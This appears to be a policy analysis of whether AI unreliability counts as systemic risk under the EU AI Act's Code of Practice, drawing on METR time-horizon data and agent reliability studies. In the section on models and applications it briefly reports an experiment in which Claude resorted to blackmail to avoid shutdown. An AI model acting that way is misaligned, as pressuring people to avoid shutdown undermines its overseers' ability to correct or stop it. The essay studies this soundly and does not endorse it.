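OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents do not show what Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI or xAI do. They are also incomplete evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, because the Code requires companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Either company may have considered unreliability in a full report to the AI Office.

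Signatories also discuss the Code in a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which aims to make the Code's application coherent, according to the European Commission. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that at the meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how analysing how a model is used after release can support risk assessment. For example, such an analysis might show that hospitals were relying on a model for a million dose checks a day. The meeting also covered copyright and "marginal-risk" clauses, which concern what a company may do when a competitor releases a potentially unsafe system. CADE's summary does not mention reliability as a separate topic.

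## Whether reliability belongs in systemic-risk assessment

Little published commentary addresses the Code's reliability item by name. The arguments for and against assessing unreliability as a source of systemic risk come mostly from wider debates about the AI Act and AI agents. One objection is that unreliability is not specific to the most advanced models. Another is that the companies that build applications should deal with it. Some critics worry that broad systemic-risk duties burden companies without making anybody safer.

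### Specificity and delegation

Weaker models make mistakes too, so on the strict reading of "specific" that the chapter's drafters favoured, ordinary mistakes would probably not count.

The reply is that people hand over longer and more important tasks as models improve. A company would not let a model that struggles with invoices run its accounts department. It might let a much better model do so, and its remaining mistakes could cost far more.

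METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes figures that bear on both arguments. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model can complete with a given chance of success, based on how long a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the 50% horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. The 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread that quotes METR's results.

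Suppose a later model has horizons eight times as long as GPT-5's. If its success rate falls with task length in the same way, it would complete a 25-minute task about 96% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-5. This supports the objection, because the better model is more reliable at the same work. But if people give it tasks of 3 hours 20 minutes, it would fail one time in five, as GPT-5 did on the shorter tasks, and each failure would spoil a larger piece of work.

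Horizons have been growing about that fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that they double about every 3.6 months, an eightfold increase in 11 months. The best public models now reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Estimates for long tasks can be very uncertain. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's older tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

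Many uses need far more than 80% reliability. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects these horizons to follow a similar trend to those at lower reliability levels. A rough extrapolation of GPT-5's curve to 99%, well beyond what METR measured, gives a horizon of about half a minute.

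Time horizons also mix reliability with capability. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Only the mixed results clearly show inconsistent performance, because the tasks it always failed may have been beyond its capabilities.

Rabanser and colleagues tried to separate the two with 12 measures that they describe as independent of raw accuracy. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and file handling, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out 24 other τ-bench tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

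| Part of reliability | How the researchers tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | They ran each task five times and compared the results, the steps taken and the computing costs | Success varied between runs for all models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so |
| Robustness | They reworded requests, changed data formats and made tools fail | Most models coped well with faults and new formats, but some did much worse when the wording changed |
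| Predictability | They asked agents to rate their confidence after each task | Recent models' confidence matched their success rates better, but on GAIA they got no better at telling successes from failures |
| Safety | They had a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Recent models broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare |

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. This supports the argument about delegation, because a company that judges a model by its accuracy may hand over work before the model is reliable enough to do it. But the two benchmarks cover a narrow range of tasks, and the researchers used only one agent set-up for each.

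The finding that smaller models can be more consistent between runs than larger ones comes closest to showing that unreliability grows with capability. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. However, an agent that always fails also gets a perfect score for consistent results, which may make weak models look more reliable than they are. Robustness, safety and the accuracy of stated confidence generally improved with model size, so the study does not show that unreliability as a whole is a problem specific to frontier models.

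These results seem to conflict with METR's, which suggest that reliability is improving about as fast as capability. The results differ largely because the two groups measure different things. METR counts successes, which helps a provider estimate how many errors will occur. Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent's failures are predictable, which affects how many of those errors people will catch.

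There is less evidence on how much people delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference (running trained models). Some researchers' coding agents cost $23,000 a day, so these researchers are clearly delegating a lot of work. But OpenAI also says humans are still central to AI development, and those humans can presumably catch many of the failures.

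Benchmarks may also overstate how well agents do in everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's benchmark. The benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam extrapolates the METR figures from a separate index of model capability. Even a much smaller gap would matter to a provider that used benchmark results to judge how often its model would fail in practice.

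None of this evidence shows a kind of unreliability unique to the best models, so the strict reading of "specific" still excludes most of it. The looser reading is more plausible for tasks that only the best models can attempt, such as a software project that would take an expert 27 hours.

In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object to the specificity requirement itself. They see no clear reason why large-scale manipulation, discrimination or hallucination should count as systemic only when the most advanced models cause it, since other models can also cause widespread disruption. They point out that research on systemic risk in finance focuses on how institutions interact rather than on each one's properties. This is a good argument for changing the definition, but signatories still have to apply the current one.

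### Models and applications

The second objection is that reliability depends on the application. A model may be reliable enough to recommend films but not to set drug doses, and the company that builds the application is better placed to judge this than the company that trained the model.

The AI Act already regulates performance at that level. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their providers must state the accuracy levels in the instructions and make the systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with backups. The high-risk class covers certain regulated products and their safety components, and systems intended for eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice.

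Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that these rules work well for agents. Their main example is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did better at Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

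They call this uneven competence "jaggedness". An agent can match or exceed people at some tasks and fail badly at others, in ways that are hard to anticipate. They also discuss an experiment in which Claude resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. That behaviour would count as misalignment under the Code, so their idea of a performance problem is broader than the Code's reliability item.

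Gardhouse and colleagues find problems with all three of Article 15's performance standards:

- **Accuracy** requires a correct answer to compare with, and many agent tasks have none. An agent that allocates scarce housing aid has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities.
- **Consistency** usually means little variation in accuracy or robustness over time, so it shares the weaknesses of those measures.
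- **Robustness** suits agents best because it concerns stable behaviour in changing conditions. But the Act focuses on technical faults and remedies such as backup systems, which would not stop an agent from pursuing its goal in an unintended way.

Article 9 partly makes up for these weaknesses by requiring providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life. But it covers only risks that providers can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The companies that use these systems often decide which tools and permissions an agent gets, but their duties related to performance are mainly logging and monitoring.

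Gardhouse and colleagues therefore consider the duties of model providers the Act's most significant response to performance problems. They regard the Code's combination of testing, scenarios, outside evaluation and repeated assessment as comparatively comprehensive. But model providers must identify, assess and mitigate performance risks only where they "reach the systemic risk threshold", and a vending machine's loss of $1,000 falls far below that threshold.

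They also think the Code's safeguards work better against a single harmful action than against an agent that gradually adopts a bad strategy over a long task. Of the four specified risks, they consider loss of control the most relevant to agents' performance. Their discussion of performance supports assessing it at the model level, but it does not mention the Code's reliability item and so does not settle what that item requires.

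Even when a performance problem is not systemic, Article 53 also requires providers of general-purpose models to give downstream companies the information they need for a good understanding of a model's capabilities and limitations. This could include the kinds of task on which the model is inconsistent. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that the duty is vague and that downstream companies have few ways to demand more than general warnings.

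Article 15 also leaves a gap because many agents are not high-risk systems. An agent that handles subscriptions for a phone company, for example, is usually not one. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would narrow this gap by counting a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A bare disclaimer would not be enough if such uses remained feasible and foreseeable.

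The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on model providers since August 2026, so those duties are enforceable for at least 16 months before Article 15 applies. The delay makes model-level assessment more useful in practice, but it does not widen the legal definition of systemic risk. Existing product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices, still apply.

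A stronger reply to the objection is that many applications can share one model's faults. Suppose 20 banks have separate payment systems, each of which fails on one day in 100, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 fail on the same day is practically zero. If they all depend on one model that fails on one day in 100, each bank's system still fails equally often, but every failure stops payments at all 20 banks. A bank that tested only its own system could not discover that the others would fail on the same days.

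Hacker and colleagues call this a single-model systemic risk, and they also describe risks from several models that fail in similar ways because they have similar training data or designs. A provider that tests only its own model could easily miss the second kind. They propose four criteria for systemic risk:

- the scale and scope of the damage;
- collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms;
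- harm that may be irreversible;
- complex connections through which failures can spread.

Enough independent mistakes could meet the first criterion, but they would be unlikely to meet the second. A shared fault that stops payments across a country could meet both. On this view, a provider should look especially for errors that many applications would make at the same time, for example after an update.

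Some evidence also suggests that reliability is partly a property of the model. Rabanser and colleagues used the same agent set-up for every model on a given benchmark, and the models still differed widely in how well they handled reworded requests. Application builders can add checks and backups, but they cannot retrain the underlying model. It therefore makes sense for the model's provider to look for weaknesses shared across applications and for each builder to decide whether the model is reliable enough for a particular job.

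### The breadth of the list

The *International AI Safety Report* treats unreliability as a risk in its own right, under malfunctions. Both editions have a separate heading for systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market. The report therefore supports taking unreliability seriously, but the AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" differently, so the report's categories do not show whether unreliability can be a source of systemic risk under the Act.

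Other critics have mostly addressed the Code's list or the Act's definition in general. During the drafting, civil-society groups complained that the list of further risks was too weak, but their complaint was not specifically about reliability. Hacker and colleagues make a more closely related argument, that current definitions overlook large-scale hallucinations, but the Code lists hallucination separately from reliability.

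Part of the case against a broad list is the staff time it would take. The Code names 37 capabilities, propensities, affordances and other factors as possible sources of systemic risk. Checking each against the four specified risks would mean considering 148 combinations, before the signatory looked at any further risks. Staff who spend months measuring everyday errors have less time to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

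Hacker and colleagues review related criticisms of EU digital law. Some critics fear that overlapping laws will make companies assess the same risks several times, which could hold back innovation. Others argue that systemic-risk duties can give an appearance of control while leaving it unclear which risks count. An undefined reliability entry is open to the second criticism, because a company could write a paragraph about reliability without measuring anything.

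The burden is smaller than one might expect from the number of entries, however, because the Code does not require a separate test for each one. A signatory can deal briefly with unreliability where mistakes would be minor or people would catch them. It can reserve the search for rare errors, which may take tens of thousands of trials, for uses where such errors could do serious harm.

Rabanser and colleagues offer a way to choose those uses. They suggest stricter requirements for agents that work without human review, and that an organisation could set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot into regular use. They report safety separately from their overall reliability score because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

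They also warn that companies could improve their scores without fixing the underlying failures, or use good scores to justify releasing an agent too early. A provider that adopted such thresholds for the Code would still need to monitor the model after release and investigate how its failures could cause harm, as well as how often it fails.
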